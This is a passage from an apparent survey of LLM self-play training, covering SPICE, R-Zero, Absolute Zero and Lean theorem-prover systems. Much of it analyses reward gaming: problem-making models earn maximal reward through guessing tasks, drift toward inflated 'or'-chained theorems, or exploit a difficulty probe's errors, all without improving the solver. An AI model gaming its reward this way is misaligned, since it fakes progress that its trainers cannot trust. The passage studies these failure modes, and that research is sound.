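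*SPICE* (Liu et al., 2025) gives the proposer documents to work from. One model acts as both the Challenger, which draws problems from a large collection of texts, and the Reasoner, which solves them. The Challenger's reward depends on the variance in the table above and is highest when the Reasoner succeeds half the time. The main training set had 20,000 documents, half from mathematical web pages and half from a collection of reasoning problems.

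| System | Outside documents | Reported gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | none | 15.2 points (7-billion-parameter coding model) |
| *R-Zero* | none | 6.49 points (4-billion-parameter model) |
| *SPICE* | 20,000 | 8.9 per cent on average |

These gains don't show whether documents help, because the starting models and benchmarks differ. The coding model in the first row started out weak at mathematics, so it had more to gain. A direct comparison by Liu and colleagues is better evidence. Across seven mathematics and four general reasoning benchmarks, *SPICE* scored higher than self-play without documents on all four base models they tried.

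One likely reason is variety. A review of the field, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), warns that a proposer without outside correction tends to choose tidy tasks like those in its original training data and neglect rarer, more demanding material such as subtle metaphors and logical paradoxes. The review covers subjects in which no program can check the answers. In these subjects the proposer also has no reliable measure of difficulty, so its tasks may swing between trivial and far too hard. Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention the extreme case, model collapse, which is known to result when a model simply trains on its own output.

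Still, documents don't remove the Challenger's incentive to set guessing tasks. Most texts contain arbitrary details, such as whether a meeting took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday. If the Reasoner can't see the document, it will answer a question with two such options correctly about half the time, and that success rate earns the Challenger the maximum reward. The Reasoner might learn a fact about the world, as the knowledge-seeking agent did from serial numbers, but it wouldn't get better at reasoning.

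### Theorem provers that drift

The clearest evidence of drift comes from mathematics. Bailey and colleagues, whose Guide kept invented theorems relevant, worked in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They describe two earlier systems that also invent their own problems. STP bases its conjectures on theorems it has already proved, and Minimo starts from only axioms.

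In Bailey and colleagues' system, an invented theorem earns

(1 − s) × the Guide's score,

where s is again the share of successful attempts out of eight. The reward is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent of its batch.

When the researchers removed the Guide and rewarded only difficulty, most invented theorems eventually ended in alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the original theorems. Their conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The change became pronounced after about 4 million generated attempts, or very roughly 100 rounds of training. From then on, the solver had many more solvable problems to train on than with the Guide, but it proved fewer of the theorems the researchers wanted it to prove.

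The chains of "or" may be a form of guessing task. To prove "A or B or C or D", a solver only has to prove one of them. If only one is provable and the solver has to guess which, it has a one-in-four chance of starting with the right one. Bailey and colleagues don't test this explanation, and long statements can be hard for other reasons.

The researchers compared several versions of the system by fitting a curve to the share of target theorems each had proved so far and estimating where it would level off.

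| Version | Result on the target theorems |
|---|---|
| Problem-maker trained with the Guide | levels off at 67.1% |
| Problem-maker trained without the Guide | levels off at 65.5% |
| Problem-maker not trained at all | worse than both, but better than using no invented problems |
| No Guide, and no unproved theorem shown to the problem-maker | no better than using no invented problems |

The difference between the first two rows is small. Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, because the estimates vary by about that much when they leave out some of the data. A drifting problem-maker was also more useful than an untrained one, which produced a limited range of problems that the solver soon mastered. So the drift wasted effort but didn't cancel the benefit of training the problem-maker.

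The last row is stronger evidence against rewarding difficulty alone. Without a target, the problem-maker earned reward by inventing many theorems that were hard for the solver but didn't help prove the target theorems. This is close to what the farming argument predicts, although the solver may have learned something that the target theorems didn't test.

With the Guide and the targets, self-play kept helping for about 200 rounds, and the final level was 7 per cent higher than without invented problems. The 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model could with four attempts at each. The solver also proved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 theorems it never proved without invented problems.

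The difficulty reward can also fall to almost nothing. Under one common training method, the solver's attempts at any given problem became nearly identical, so on almost every problem they all succeeded or all failed. The problem-maker gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

Two other papers from 2026 try to replace or supplement the success rate. *CompassPlay* argues that the success rate doesn't show how much a task would help the solver, so it compares gradients instead. A lucky guess about a scrambler wouldn't reliably push the solver in a useful direction, so guessing tasks should do badly on this measure. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to pick out promising tasks. Tasks that the probe rated highly but the solver failed become negative examples for the next version of the probe. This corrects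 the probe when a generator learns to exploit its errors about difficulty, but a task the solver gets right by luck would still look promising.

### Success rates and learning progress

Absolute Zero's general framework defines the proposer's reward as the expected improvement from training on a task. The system Zhao and colleagues built uses the solver's success rate instead, because measuring the improvement for every task would take a lot of compute. The success rate measures how well the solver does before it trains on the task, whereas Schmidhuber's reward depends on what changes after training.

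The two rewards therefore fail on different tasks. A solver never gets better at guessing the scrambler's output, so a reward for improvement would correctly ignore such tasks, but a reward based on success rate treats them as ideal. With the cipher device, every attempt to decrypt the stream fails before the device reveals its 128-bit key, and every attempt succeeds afterwards if the solver can run the cipher. Absolute Zero's formula gives zero reward in both cases, while compression progress gives 8 billion bits. So the absence of encrypted streams from these experiments doesn't show that an agent rewarded for compression progress would avoid them.

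Most of the runs were also too short to rule out drift under the reward they did use. The published settings of the main Absolute Zero run imply that it generated a little under a million responses, counting the eight attempts at each proposed task. Bailey and colleagues saw their problem-maker go wrong after about 4 million responses, and they believe they noticed only because they trained for longer than earlier projects. The number of responses it takes may differ between programming and theorem proving. The models were also small by current standards, mostly 3 to 14 billion parameters, and a more capable problem-maker might find the scrambler much sooner.
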